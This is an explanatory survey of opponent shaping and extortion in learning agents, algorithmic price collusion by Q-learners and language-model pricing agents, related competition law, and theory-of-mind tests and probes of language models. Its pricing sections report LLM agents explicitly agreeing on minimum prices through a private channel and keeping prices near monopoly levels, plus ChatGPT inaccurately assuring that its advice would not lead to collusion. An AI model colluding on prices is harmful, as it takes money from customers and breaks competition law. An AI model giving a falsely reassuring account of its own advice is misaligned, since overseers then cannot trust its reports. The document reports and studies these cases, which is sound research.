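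For an example, add 2 points to every entry in the first table, so that mutual cooperation pays 1 each, mutual defection pays 0, and a lone defector gets 2 while the cooperator loses 1. Suppose the extortioner always defects after a defection by its opponent, and cooperates 80% of the time after a cooperation. These are the long-run averages per round:

| How often the opponent cooperates | Opponent earns | Extortioner earns |
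|---|---|---|
| Never | 0 | 0 |
| Half the time | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Always | 0.6 | 1.2 |

Each time the opponent cooperates, it gives up 1 point and gains 1.6 on average in the next round, so a naive learner will learn to cooperate every time. The extortioner then scores twice as much as its victim, and more than it would from mutual cooperation. The victim keeps cooperating because it still does better than it would under mutual defection.

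The language-model shaper pushed its opponent's score below the mutual-defection score, which no fixed strategy can do to an opponent that responds well. The shaper probably relied on timing. Once the opponent had learned to cooperate and had almost stopped trying anything else, it had little experience left from which to learn that defecting would raise its score.

Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games*, directly tested the importance of timing. Their method, DUOS, trains a neural network to act as an agent's learning rule. After each match of 20 rounds, the network updates the agent's policy using the agent's own experience, without access to the opponent's policy parameters or rewards. Against a naive learner, each side at first cooperated in about half the rounds. By the end of 50 matches, the naive learner was cooperating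 in 92.9% of rounds and DUOS in only 16.4%. Mutual cooperation earned each side 3 points, while a lone defector earned 5 and a lone cooperator 0, so the naive learner was left with about 0.6 points a round.

The researchers then replayed the matches with DUOS using its final policy from the start, and the naive learner cooperated in only 14.1% of rounds. DUOS therefore succeeded because of how its policy changed over time, while a true extortion strategy would have worked with a fixed policy.

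DUOS doesn't shape its opponents in every game. In the Coin Game, it learned a rule almost identical to ordinary reinforcement learning. DUOS had the best average score over five games in a tournament, but the tournament left out Advantage Alignment because the researchers could not reproduce its published results.

### From exploitation to cooperation

If two of the extortioners in the example play each other, each cooperates at most 80% as often as the other did in the previous round, so cooperation dies out and both earn nothing. Either one could earn 0.6 by always cooperating instead. So if both are still learning, each pushes the other towards cooperation.

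Alexander Meulemans and others described such a mechanism in 2025, using separate naive learners and shapers. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (2026), Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues asked whether ordinary training could produce it without that separation. Their agents played 100-round games with the shifted payoffs from the example. Each learning agent played half its games against another learning agent and half against simple opponents with five fixed, randomly chosen probabilities of cooperating. The agents weren't told which opponent they faced and had to infer it from the moves.

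One of the two training methods, Predictive Policy Improvement, uses a single recurrent network that predicts the agent's next observation, reward and action. The network serves as a world model, which the agent uses to simulate the next 15 rounds. It also models the opponent, because the observations include the other player's moves. Its predictions of the agent's own actions serve as a policy prior, which describes what the agent would usually do. The agent combines this prior with the returns from its simulated rounds using the same formula as Cicero's planner, except that the prior reflects its own habits rather than human ones. Weis and colleagues gave the returns little weight, so a predicted advantage of 10 points raises an action's relative odds by only about 10%. After playing 20,000 games with this slightly better policy, the agent retrains its network on all the games so far, which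 makes the improvement part of the new prior. It repeats this process 30 times. The method is a practical approximation of the self-predicting agents in Meulemans's theory.

Agents trained this way learned to cooperate with each other, as did agents trained with A2C, a standard reinforcement learning method. Weis and colleagues then analyzed the process in three steps.

They first trained an agent only against the fixed opponents. The agent learned to use in-context learning to identify its opponent during a game and switch to the best response. Playing against this agent is much like playing against a naive learner that updates very fast.

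Next, they froze that agent and trained a new one against it. The new agent learned to extort the frozen one by making it adapt towards cooperation while keeping the larger share for itself. The new agent earned about 0.9 points a round, and the A2C version about 1.25, compared with 1 for mutual cooperation.

Finally, they trained two extortioners against each other. As a game went on, each one's attempts to extort the other led the other to cooperate more. Training then reinforced that behaviour in the agents' weights, and both came to cooperate.

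The A2C pairs were less stable in this last step. They moved towards cooperation at first, but some later fell back into defection, which Weis and colleagues attribute to unstable training. The A2C pairs are the cleaner test of whether mutual extortion is enough by itself, because the other method starts with a network trained on 200,000 games between fixed random opponents, some of which would have rewarded cooperation, and the A2C extortioners had no such start. Mutual extortion got cooperation started in these pairs but did not always sustain it. In the full mixed population, however, A2C agents did settle on cooperation.

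The researchers ran two ablations, each removing one ingredient of the training, and both ended in mutual defection. In one, the agents learned at the start of each game whom they were facing, either through a fixed opponent's exact probabilities or through a signal that marked another learner. An agent with this information can respond well to each fixed opponent and still learn a separate habit of defecting against anything marked as a learner. In the other ablation, the learning agents played only each other. Without fixed opponents, they had little reason to learn to adapt during a game.

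### Why it helps to be exploitable

An agent that always defects is safe from extortion, but it also gives its partner nothing to gain by cooperating. An agent that adapts can be exploited because its behaviour depends on how the partner treats it. For the same reason, the partner can win its cooperation. The uncertainty about whom it is facing keeps an agent in the mixed population responsive, since a fixed habit of defecting would cost it points against opponents that reciprocate. (Between competing sellers, the same responsiveness could keep prices high at the buyers' expense.)

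Shaping benefits both agents only if both can do it. Pairs of DUOS agents reached 99.8% cooperation by the end of their matches. Their cooperation is weaker evidence than that of Weis and colleagues' agents, because in training games between copies, Lee and colleagues credited each copy with the average of the two returns, which rewards cooperation directly. Weis and colleagues gave each agent only its own reward.

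When only one agent can shape the other, how well the other does depends on how far ahead the shaper plans. In Foerster and colleagues' test of LOLA against a naive learner, LOLA averaged −1.28 and the naive learner −1.54, while two naive learners averaged −1.99 each, so the naive learner also gained from being shaped. The language-model shaper and DUOS trained on their effects over many of the opponent's updates, and left the opponent with a far lower score than mutual cooperation would have given it.

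A learner could protect itself by comparing its average reward with what it can guarantee itself, much as the suspicious receiver in the ultimatum game checked its total. In the prisoner's dilemma, it would go back to defecting whenever it averaged less than it would get from mutual defection. This would have stopped the language-model shaper from holding its opponent at 0.10, but it would not stop ordinary extortion, because the victim in the example gets 0.6 points a round and would get nothing by defecting.

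## Pricing agents: collusion with and without a model of the rival

Two competing sellers face a kind of repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which cooperating means keeping prices high at their customers' expense and defecting means undercutting the other seller.

Most of the experiments below use the same simulated market or a close variant. Each unit costs a seller $1 to supply. In the version with two sellers, suppose there are 100 potential customers. Most go to the cheaper seller, some prefer one product regardless of price, and some buy nothing if both prices are high.

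| Seller A's price | Seller B's price | A's profit | B's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1.47 | $1.47 | $22 | $22 |
| $1.93 | $1.93 | $34 | $34 |
| $1.66 | $1.93 | $41 | $20 |

The competitive price is $1.47, the Nash equilibrium of a single round. The monopoly price, which one owner of both firms would choose, is $1.93. If both sellers charge $1.93, A can earn about $7 more in the next round by cutting its price to $1.66. But if B responds by charging $1.47 from then on, A's best reply is to charge $1.47 too, and it earns about $12 less in every later round than if both had stayed at $1.93. A therefore does better to stay at $1.93 if it expects this response and values a dollar in the next round at more than about 40 cents now.

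### Learners that see only past prices

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, let pairs of simple learning programs set prices in this market. The programs used Q-learning, which keeps a table of estimates of how much each action will earn in each situation. The situation, s, was the pair of prices from the previous round, and the action, a, was one of 15 prices, so the table had 225 × 15 = 3,375 entries. After each round, the program updated one entry:

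new Q(s, a) = (1 − α) · Q(s, a) + α · [profit + δ · highest Q(s′, a′)]

Here s′ is the new pair of prices, a′ is any price the program could choose next, α is the learning rate, and δ is the value now of a dollar earned in the next round, set at 0.95. At first the programs chose prices at random, but over time they increasingly chose the price with the highest estimate.

Such a program does not predict the rival's next price. Calvano and colleagues write that it treats rivals' actions "just like any other possibly relevant state variable", which makes it a naive learner. Its table can still reflect how the rival tends to behave. If low profits usually follow a price cut, the estimate for cutting falls, whether the cause is the rival's retaliation or something unrelated, such as the weather.

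The programs learned to charge high prices without communicating. Across a wide range of settings, they earned 70% to 90% of the extra profit that a monopoly would make over competitive sellers. In the main experiment, the share fell from 85% with two sellers (which would be about $32 each in the example) to 64% with three and 56% with four.

To find out what kept prices high, Calvano and colleagues forced one trained program to cut its price for a single round. If both programs had been charging $1.78, the rival cut its price to about $1.54 in the next round, and both usually returned to their old prices within five to seven rounds. The cut left the program that made it worse off overall in more than 95% of cases.

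The program that had been forced to cut its price also kept it low after regaining control, although the rival's last price was still high. Calvano and colleagues interpret this as anticipating the punishment. This is the closest thing to predicting the rival in their experiment, but the program only needed a table recording that a low price had earned the most after that pair of prices.

### Collusion or poor exploration?

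A program may also keep its price high because it has never discovered that undercutting is profitable. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) attributes this objection to Ibrahim Abada and Xavier Lambin, who blamed seemingly collusive prices on imperfect exploration. Other researchers had found high prices even among programs with no memory of past prices, which could not have punished a rival for undercutting.

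In *Algorithmic collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2023) replied by comparing two ways of exploring in a market with identical products, a cost of 1 and a monopoly price of 2. In the first method, every estimate starts far too high, so a program tries each price until the results lower its estimate. Programs without memory then settled on high prices by mistake. In the second method, which the 2020 experiment had used, programs try prices at random. Programs without memory then settled at about 1.07, the lowest available price above cost. Programs with memory charged high prices only if they gave future profit enough weight for punishment to deter undercutting. Poor exploration therefore explains some of the high prices in this literature, but it doesn't easily explain why prices in the second method depended on memory and the weight given to future profit.

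Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026) reopened the dispute in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*. They trained 1,024 pairs of Q-learners in the 2020 market and reproduced the response to a forced price cut. When they forced one program to raise its price instead, the rival in 960 pairs dropped its price much as it had after a cut. About nine in ten pairs would return to the same prices, or the same cycle of prices, from any starting point. A return to high prices after a cut is therefore weak evidence that the programs follow a rule for punishing cheating.

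Lopes de Moraes and De Losso also tested the programs against a scripted seller that kept its price high until a program undercut it, then charged the competitive price forever. Within four rounds, 77% of the programs undercut this seller. They conclude that the programs have no working model of their opponent.

When the researchers stopped all learning and paired programs from different training runs, the collusion mostly disappeared. Prices fell from 67% of the way between the competitive and monopoly levels to 13%. Calvano and colleagues had found in 2020 that such pairs could partly restore collusion if they kept learning, but this took tens of thousands of rounds. The Hanabi agents similarly scored well with copies of themselves and badly with agents they had not trained with.

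Cheating with a one-round price cut didn't pay in 92% of pairs. But the researchers calculated that the best long-term plan against each program's fixed policy would earn 17.5% more on average than going along with the high prices (10.4% in five pairs trained until their behaviour was stable, as in the original experiment). An agent would need an accurate model of its rival to find that plan. Collusion lasted in these pairs partly because neither program could predict the other well enough to exploit it.

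These results may not hold for better learning methods. The newer algorithms in Frick's *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) could reach a collusive outcome within 50,000 rounds, whereas the Q-learners needed about 850,000 with middling settings. If sellers changed prices once a minute, that would be five weeks instead of 19 months. In 36% of the simulations, the algorithms learned punishments that made a one-round deviation unprofitable. In the others, deviating usually gained only hundredths of a percent.

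### High prices without any threat

Economists have usually explained high prices among competing sellers either by threats of punishment or by a seller's failure to maximise its profit. In *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats*, Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues (2024) proved that high prices can arise without either. Quanta Magazine covered the result in *The Game Theory of How Algorithms Can Drive Up Prices* (2025).

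In their model, the first seller uses a no-regret algorithm, which in the long run earns nearly as much as the best single price would have earned against the rival's actual prices. The second seller then picks a fixed mix of prices and draws from it at random each round. Its prices don't respond to what the first seller does, so it can't threaten the first seller.

Suppose the product costs nothing to supply, the monopoly price is $10, prices are in whole dollars, and the cheaper seller gets the sale. The second seller charges $10 half the time and $5 the other half.

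| First seller's price | How often it makes the sale | First seller's average income | Second seller's average income |
|---|---|---|---|
| $4 | Always | $4.00 | $0 |
| $9 | Half the time | $4.50 | $2.50 |

The first seller learns to charge $9, because undercutting every time would earn it less. Customers pay $7 on average, while ordinary competition would drive the price down to about $1. The second seller has in effect shaped what the first seller learns, without needing a model of the first seller. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues show that prices rise as long as the second seller finds a policy that earns at least as much as random pricing.

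The theorems guarantee only small price increases, though the numerical results suggest that prices can reach about 74% of the monopoly level. The result also depends on the two sellers using different kinds of algorithm. If both use common no-regret algorithms in a market where the cheaper seller takes every sale, prices fall to the competitive level.

Prices can also rise because a seller ignores its rival. Suppose two petrol stations tend to raise their prices on the same days. Each loses few customers when it does, and if it leaves the other's price out of its calculations, it concludes that its customers don't care much about price and charges more. Calvano and colleagues mentioned this possibility in 2020 and called it "collusion by mistake". *Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices* (2026) identifies conditions under which simple programs that estimate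 demand and then choose the most profitable price end up charging more than the competitive price, without punishments or learned threats.

This matters in practice because firms may not use Q-learning much. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) finds no evidence that Q-learning is widespread in real pricing. It also recommends distinguishing high prices from collusion, since algorithms can also raise prices without colluding.

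### Language models as sellers

A language model can set prices without hundreds of thousands of rounds of practice. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) put pairs of GPT-4 agents in the two-seller market for 300 rounds. Each agent saw up to 100 rounds of past prices and its own sales and profits, along with notes it had written to itself. Its instructions were to maximise long-run profit, with no mention of collusion or of the rival also being a program.

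The researchers compared two versions of the instructions, with 21 runs of each. In one, they told the agent not to do anything that would undermine profitability. In the other, they pointed out that charging less than a competitor usually means selling more. Prices were above the competitive level with both, but the first version led to higher prices and nearly the full monopoly profit. The main findings also held with GPT-5.2, a much newer model.

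Fish and colleagues looked for evidence that the agents expected retaliation. Of 88,419 sentences in the agents' plans, 239 mentioned a price war, nearly all of them about avoiding one. Because a written plan may not be the real reason for a price, the researchers also returned to early rounds of finished runs and replaced the agent's plan with a sentence about avoiding price wars. This raised the agent's next price by about 4 cents in a market like the one in the example. Sentences about undercutting lowered it by about the same amount.

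This shows that the agents act on their notes, but it is weaker evidence that they predict their rivals. The implanted sentences were advice, such as to avoid drastic price drops, and an agent could follow it without forming any expectation about its rival. A cleaner test would implant only a forecast. Half the agents would read that the rival matches every price cut and half that it never does, and researchers would check whether the two groups set different prices.

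The agents responded only slightly to each other's prices. When a rival's price was 10 cents lower, an agent with the first set of instructions charged about 1 cent less in the next round, and an agent with the second set charged about 0.2 cents less. If these averages also apply to large cuts, a seller could undercut its rival and keep most of the gain. The high prices would then come more from the agents' caution than from punishment of price cuts.

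Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (August 2026) described a similar game with three to eight agents, all with the same wholesale cost and each trying to maximise its own profit. When the agents had a private channel, they started colluding almost at once, and by the third round they had explicitly agreed on minimum prices. One agent wrote in the first round that "a price war just burns everyone's margin", predicting how competition would affect all of them before it had any history with its rivals.

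Anthropic then removed every direct way for the agents to communicate, and they still matched one another's prices to the penny using a public list of prices. Matching is weak evidence of collusion, because competing sellers of identical goods also end up charging the same price, and Anthropic doesn't say how far above cost these prices were. Matching also doesn't show that the agents predicted each other, because copies of one model can choose the same price by reacting to the same list in the same way. Anthropic presents the experiment as an example of similar agents acting alike.

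### Markets of mixed models

Real competitors may buy their pricing agents from different companies. In *Who Leads and Who Collects*, Lee (2026) simulated markets with four sellers, using small, cheap models from four companies with their reasoning turned off or set to the minimum. In these markets, the competitive price is 1.33 and the monopoly price is 2.05. Each combination of models played 20 runs of 200 rounds without communicating.

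| Sellers | Share of extra monopoly profit | Runs in which prices settled |
|---|---|---|
| Four Claude | 79% | 19 |
| Four Gemini | 72% | 19 |
| Four DeepSeek | 24% | 14 |
| Four GPT | −15% | 0 |
| Two Gemini, two Claude | 92% | 20 |
| Two Gemini, two DeepSeek | 73% | 14 |
| Two Claude, two DeepSeek | 33% | 16 |
| One of each | 2% | 5 |

GPT's score was negative because its prices usually drifted so far above the monopoly level that the sellers lost their customers, not because it competed harder. Mixing models made no clear difference on average, and most of the effects of particular combinations could be due to chance. But the Gemini and Claude agents kept prices close to the monopoly level even though they had never trained together. Q-learners from different training runs mostly failed to do this. The language models' coordination must therefore come at least partly from something each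 model had before it entered the market.

Lee's data suggest that this is mostly habit. Gemini opened at exactly 3.00 in every run and Claude at 2.50. Both lowered their prices for about 30 rounds, then almost stopped changing them. After that, when a rival newly undercut Gemini, Gemini lowered its own price in the next round only 22% of the time. DeepSeek benefited from this in markets with two of each model, where it charged an average of 1.79 to Gemini's 1.85 and earned more.

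DeepSeek may have learned from the price history that Gemini would not respond, but it might equally have undercut any rival. Its notes mentioned undercutting in 68% of rounds and price wars in 53%. Lee treats such notes as descriptions, not as evidence of what caused the prices.

In four of the 20 all-Gemini runs, the sellers stayed at their opening price of 3.00 and earned less than half of what they would have earned under competition. In their notes, they called this a stable cooperative equilibrium. By Lee's demand formula, a seller that cut its price to 2.00 while the others stayed at 3.00 would have earned about 14 times as much in that round. The agents could use game-theory terms without working out what a different price would earn.

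Collusion between language-model agents can also outlast the incentive that produced it, as Cahyono (2026), in *Sticky Collusion*, found.

### Evidence from petrol stations

The best-known field evidence comes from Germany, where pricing software for petrol stations became widely available in 2017. Lee cites a 2024 study by Stephanie Assad and co-authors of places where two stations competed. Profit margins rose after both stations adopted the software, but not when only one did. The stations hadn't disclosed when they adopted it, so the researchers inferred the dates from abrupt changes in how each station set its prices.

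Rising costs don't easily explain this pattern, and neither does software that sets better prices for each station separately. The pattern suggests that the programs' effect on each other matters, but Calvano and colleagues pointed out in 2023 that field studies of this kind typically can't identify the mechanism behind the high prices. The German result could come from two programs that had learned to punish price cuts, or from two that each ignored the other and misjudged their customers.

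### What the law prohibits

Competition law mostly targets agreements. In the United States, courts require evidence of an agreement to find sellers liable for price-fixing under the Sherman Act, and similar prices alone are not enough. The minimum prices that Anthropic's agents negotiated would have been a textbook violation if human managers had agreed on them. It's less clear who would be liable when no person intended to collude. The agents that only watched a public price list made no agreement.

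Recent American cases have mainly involved competitors that use the same software. In August 2025, a federal appeals court upheld the dismissal of a lawsuit against Las Vegas hotels that had licensed the same pricing program, ruling that the separate licences did not in themselves restrain trade. In November 2025, the Justice Department proposed a settlement with RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords. The settlement would restrict RealPage's use of competing landlords' private data.

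New York and California have gone further. Since December 2025, New York has banned landlords from setting rents with software that pools data from several landlords and recommends prices. A California law that took effect in January 2026 covers all industries. It prohibits businesses from using a shared pricing algorithm as part of an agreement to restrain trade, and from pressuring another business to adopt the prices such an algorithm recommends. It also makes cases easier to bring, because a complaint no longer has to rule out that the sellers acted independently.

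These laws and cases concern sellers linked by a shared program or shared data, so they fit poorly with two separately trained agents that see only each other's public prices, as in most of the experiments above. Banning algorithms that punish price cuts might not keep prices down, because Arunachaleswaran and colleagues' result shows that prices can rise without such punishment. Blaming the seller that raised the price would also be awkward, because in Lee's markets Gemini kept prices high and its rivals took more of the profit.

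Firms may still be held responsible for what their agents do. Fish and colleagues quote Daniel Glad, a senior official in the Justice Department's criminal antitrust enforcement, who told a conference in 2026 that "'The model did it' is not compliance." A firm also can't rely on asking the model about the risk of collusion. When Fish and colleagues asked ChatGPT in 2024 whether its pricing advice would lead to collusion with other sellers, it replied that it would not.

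## Language models tested on what others believe

The language models that set prices sometimes wrote about price wars in their notes, but this is weak evidence that they predicted their rivals' behavior. A more direct test is to tell a model a short story and ask what one of the characters believes.

*Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others* (Zhu, Zhang and Wang, 2024) uses stories like this one. Noor, a barista, fills a pitcher with oat milk, and a coworker then replaces it with almond milk. In one version, Noor sees the swap and believes the pitcher contains almond milk. In the other, she doesn't see it, so she falsely believes the pitcher still contains oat milk. Researchers need both versions because a model that always named the original milk would pass the false-belief version without tracking what Noor saw.

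Some benchmarks, or standard sets of test questions, extend this idea to beliefs about beliefs. A first-order question is about what Noor believes, a second-order question is about what her coworker thinks she believes, and so on. These orders count the beliefs in the question, so they don't exactly match the orders of reasoning in the bargaining games. Some benchmarks use conversations instead of stories. Others have the model predict what a character will do next or plan how to change someone's beliefs.

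### The simple questions

In 2023, Michal Kosinski argued that theory of mind might have emerged in language models as a by-product of training on text. According to *A Survey of Large Language Models for Perception and Measurement* (2026), he found that a version of GPT-3.5 answered 93% of false-belief questions correctly. Tomer Ullman replied that the models failed after small changes to the stories, such as making a container transparent. This suggested that the models had learned how such stories usually go. Critics made a similar point about ToMnet.

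Later models do much better on simple questions. In one experiment in *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), models estimated how likely a character was to look for an object in each of several containers. Human adults who know where the object is tend to overestimate the chance that the character will look there. GPT-5 gave almost perfect answers and showed no such bias, while the older GPT-4o was inconsistent.

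### Higher-order questions that are easier than they look

Suppose Amy and Ben both see a cake go into the fridge. Ben leaves, and Amy moves the cake to the cupboard. Where does Amy think Ben thinks the cake is? The answer is the fridge, and a model has to separate what Amy knows from what she knows Ben saw to work that out. But if Ben had stayed and watched, the answer would be the cupboard, and a model could get it right by giving the cake's actual location.

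You, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Belief Nesting*, turned this difference into a measure. For a question about a chain of k people, they cut the question off after each person in turn and find the latest event that settles the shortened question. If s₁ is the event that settles what Amy thinks, and s₂ the event that settles what Amy thinks Ben thinks, then

effective order = number of different events among s₁, s₂, …, sₖ

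In the cake story, the effective order is 2 if Ben leaves and 1 if he stays, although the question is the same.

By this measure, many benchmarks are easier than their labels suggest. In three of them, You and colleagues counted how many of the highest-order questions needed a separate event for every belief. The share was 36.2% in ToMi, 6.6% in ExploreToM and 2.5% in Hi-ToM. In 85% of Hi-ToM's fourth-order questions, the correct answer was the same as the object's real location or the answer to a shorter question. Winnie Street and co-authors used another benchmark, MoToMQA, to support their claim that language models have reached adult human performance on higher-order theory of mind. Its levels run from two to six, but none of its statements above level three needed a separate event for every belief.

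You and colleagues then wrote their own benchmark, HopToM, with 1,000 questions that all do. Its stories and dialogues include people who arrive late, watch in secret, lie or misread what they see. These are the percentages of questions the models answered correctly without extended reasoning.

| Model | 1st order | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 92.0 | 62.0 | 58.5 | 32.5 | 36.0 |
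| Claude Opus 5.5 | 69.5 | 33.0 | 42.5 | 16.0 | 21.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 72.5 | 34.5 | 41.0 | 17.0 | 16.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 60.0 | 49.0 | 32.5 | 14.5 | 14.0 |

With extended reasoning turned on, the four models averaged 60.5% at fourth order and 57.9% at fifth. The low scores in the table are therefore due more to the models answering immediately than to a limit on what they can work out, and newer models may do better still. People also did poorly in a small pilot, answering 6.7% of the fourth-order questions correctly, but they had to answer from memory, while the models had access to the text.

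At fourth order, 75% of the wrong answers from Gemma 4 31B and 50% of those from Qwen3-32B, two open models, were correct answers to a shorter version of the question. In these cases, the models had looked up a real belief in the story, but the wrong person's. When the researchers blocked the models' access to single paragraphs of the story, they found that correct answers depended mainly on the paragraph that settled the full question, while wrong answers of this type depended mainly on the paragraph that settled the shorter one.

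Models did better with a method called HopTrace, in which the model only converts the story into a list of who saw each event and who knew that they saw it. An ordinary program then answers the questions from that list. Even without extended reasoning, this raised the average to 70.3% at fourth order and 81.0% at fifth. The program applies the same rule that the researchers used to define correct answers, so it was almost certain to answer correctly from a correct list. The remaining errors came from mistakes in the models' lists.

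### Knowing a belief and using it

An agent that deals with people needs to predict what they will do, which takes one more step than naming their beliefs. *SimpleToM* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) tests that step with 1,147 two-sentence stories, each followed by three questions. In one story, a can of Pringles contains mouldy chips, and Mary picks it up in a supermarket and walks to the cashier. The questions ask whether Mary is aware of the mould, whether she will pay for the chips or report the mould, and, if she paid, whether that was reasonable.

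Each question has two possible answers, so guessing would score 50%.

| Model | Awareness | Behaviour | Judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95.6% | 49.5% | 15.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 97.9% | 67.0% | 24.9% |
| o1-preview | 95.6% | 84.1% | 59.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.3% | 73.8% | 65.8% |
| GPT-5 | 98.5% | 64.4% | 40.0% |

GPT-5 is the newest model in these results, so they don't show whether the gap persists in the models of late 2026.

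A score far below 50% points to a systematic mistake, probably that the model answers as if the character knew everything in the story. In another example, a venomous snake is hidden in Emily's toolbox, and a neighbour sees her carrying it. GPT-4o predicted that the neighbour would keep away and call animal control. It gave the same answer when told to think step by step, because its reasoning covered the danger of the snake but not whether the neighbour knew about it.

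The judgement scores are harder to interpret than the behaviour scores because the judgement question doesn't specify whose knowledge to use. Buying mouldy chips is reasonable given what Mary knows, but a bad idea given what the reader knows. The behaviour question doesn't have this ambiguity, although a reader may expect a detail like the mould to matter later in the story.

Reminding the models of their own answers to the awareness question raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's behaviour score from 67.0% to 96.9% and GPT-4o's from 49.5% to 82.8%. The models could mostly infer an action from a belief when reminded of the belief, but they often failed to consider it unprompted.

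*Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (Saxena, Janzen and Maaß, 2026) found the same pattern in three small open models. Llama-3.1-8B recognised what characters knew 99.4% of the time but predicted their behaviour correctly only 28.9% of the time, or 63.2% with a reminder. Giving it solved examples instead of the reminder raised its behaviour score to 66.0% but lowered its judgement score from 26.2% to 14.0%, so the examples hadn't taught it to use beliefs across different kinds of question. Gu and colleagues had measured 38.5% for behaviour and 54.6% for judgement with the same model, which suggests that scores also depend on how researchers ask the questions and read the answers.

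### Beliefs inside the network

Answers alone can't show whether a model keeps track of beliefs or matches patterns in the text. Zhu and colleagues therefore trained probes on the internal activity of Mistral-7B, a small language model. They gave it a story about someone like Noor, followed by a statement such as "The milk pitcher contains almond milk." They trained one set of probes to detect whether the statement was true in the story, which the researchers treat as the model's own belief, and another to detect whether the main character would think it true.

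The probes read activity from attention heads, the parts of the network that move information between words. Activity in many heads showed whether the statement was true. Most heads held no information about the character's belief, but for a small group in the middle layers, the probes identified that belief correctly more than 80% of the time.

To test whether the model uses this information, the researchers altered the activity of the most informative heads while the model answered. They pushed it in the direction that the probes associated with "the character believes this, but it is false". On first-order questions, accuracy rose from 33% to 66% when the character had a false belief and fell from 95% to 85% when the belief was true. Pushing the activity in random directions had almost no effect.

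The push raised the share of stories in which the model got both versions right from 31% to 58%. If it had only made the model more inclined to give the false-belief answer whatever the character saw, the loss on one version should have been about as large as the gain on the other. So the model must have had some information about what the character saw that it wasn't using well. The same push helped less with questions about actions, raising accuracy in false-belief stories from 30% to 40%.

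*Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) traces step by step how language models, mainly Llama-3-70B, keep track of what characters in a story believe. In each story, one character fills a container with a drink, then another character fills a second container with a different drink. The model must then say what one of the characters believes a certain container holds.

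The model reads the story before the question, so it has to store information in a form it can find later. It labels each character, container and drink by whether it came first or second. It stores the labels of the matching character and container alongside each drink. To answer the question, the model uses the labels of the character and container in the question to find the label of the matching drink. It then uses that label to retrieve the drink's name. The researchers call this retrieval a lookback.

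The researchers tested this account by copying the model's internal activity from one story into another. In the story that received the activity, the drinks were beer and then coffee, and the right answer was coffee. In the story it came from, the right answer was tea, which came first. When the researchers copied activity from the middle layers, the model answered "beer", which appeared only in the receiving story. The copied activity must have represented something like "the first drink" and not the word "tea". When they copied activity from later layers, where the model had already retrieved the name, it answered "tea".

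Another lookback tracks who saw what. If the story says that Bob can see what Carla does, the model marks that sentence and later uses the mark to add Carla's drink to what Bob knows. Copying the model's activity for this sentence into its processing of a story where Bob can't see Carla changed its answer from "unknown" to the name of the drink.

This is strong evidence of a systematic method, because pattern matching on familiar stories wouldn't produce "beer". But the stories had only two characters and stated outright who could see whom, and the researchers used only examples the model answered correctly. The experiment doesn't show how a model works out that Mary can't see into a sealed can.

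Language models may not store other people's beliefs separately from facts. Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, gave models sentences in which Anna believes a red cup is blue. Changing the part of a model's internal activity that held the colour affected answers about Anna's belief and about reality roughly equally. A different part, active when the model processed the question, determined which of the two it reported. They found this in three families of open models with about seven billion parameters.

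This arrangement might explain the SimpleToM results. A question about what Mary thinks prompts the model to report a belief, but a question about what she will do doesn't, so the model may answer from the real situation by default. Nobody appears to have tested this, but researchers could do so by switching the model to the belief setting while it answers behaviour questions.

### Hide-and-seek against opponents with known beliefs

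A story gives a model all the evidence about a character's beliefs before the question, but in a game the other player's beliefs keep changing in response to the model's own moves. *Beyond Successful Play* (Xie, Zhao and Wilson, 2026) tested how language models handle these changing beliefs in 50 rounds of hide-and-seek with two hiding places. The seeker gains a point for choosing the same place as the hider and loses a point otherwise, and the hider's score is the reverse.

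The opponents were programs that reason at order 0, 1 or 2, and three simpler programs that follow habits. The researchers had the programs' code, so in every round they knew how likely the opponent was to choose each place and how likely it thought the model was to choose each place. They could then separately measure the model's points, its predictions of the opponent's move, and its reports of what the opponent believed.

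Scores depended heavily on the opponent. As a hider, Gemma 4 31B with extended reasoning averaged 43.9 points a game against a program that repeats a move after winning and switches after losing. Against the order-2 program it averaged −1.8, below the zero that tossing a coin would have averaged. Larger models didn't reliably do better against the order-2 program. The 3-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 lost 4.9 points a game as seeker and 11.1 as hider, while the 72-billion-parameter version lost 13.0 and 16.1.

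Training on examples of good moves raised the score of a seven-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 against the order-2 program from −13.5 to +2.3 points a game as seeker and from −14.4 to −1.2 as hider. Choosing moves by coin toss would score about as well as the trained model, so it may only have become less predictable. A version also trained to write out its reasoning improved too, but its forecasts and belief reports were less accurate than always guessing 50%.

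The researchers then trained the same model directly on the opponents' true move probabilities. It forecast very well when given the opponent's type and settings. Without that information, its average squared error was more than four times as large. Further training, with the information left out of half the examples, cut the error by about a third. Forecasts improved for the order-1 and order-2 programs but got worse for the order-0 program.

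The researchers ran several tests on GPT-5.4 to find out whether a stronger model had the same difficulty. They gave it records of past games, so its answers could not affect what the opponent did next.

| What GPT-5.4 received | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The opponent's exact rules, and its own earlier calculations | Forecasts almost exactly right | 52 of 54 |
| Only the moves so far | Squared error of its belief reports | 0.027 (constant guess: 0.013) |
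| The moves and its own belief report | Choices that matched the best action | 36 of 54 (66.7%) |
| The moves and the opponent's true belief | Choices that matched the best action | 52 of 54 (96.3%) |

GPT-5.4 could carry out the opponent's calculations when given the rules, and it chose well when told the opponent's belief. It was much worse at inferring that belief from the moves. The moves contained enough information for a better forecast, since a small predictor given the same moves had about a third of GPT-5.4's forecasting error, though it had the advantage of training on other games with these opponents.

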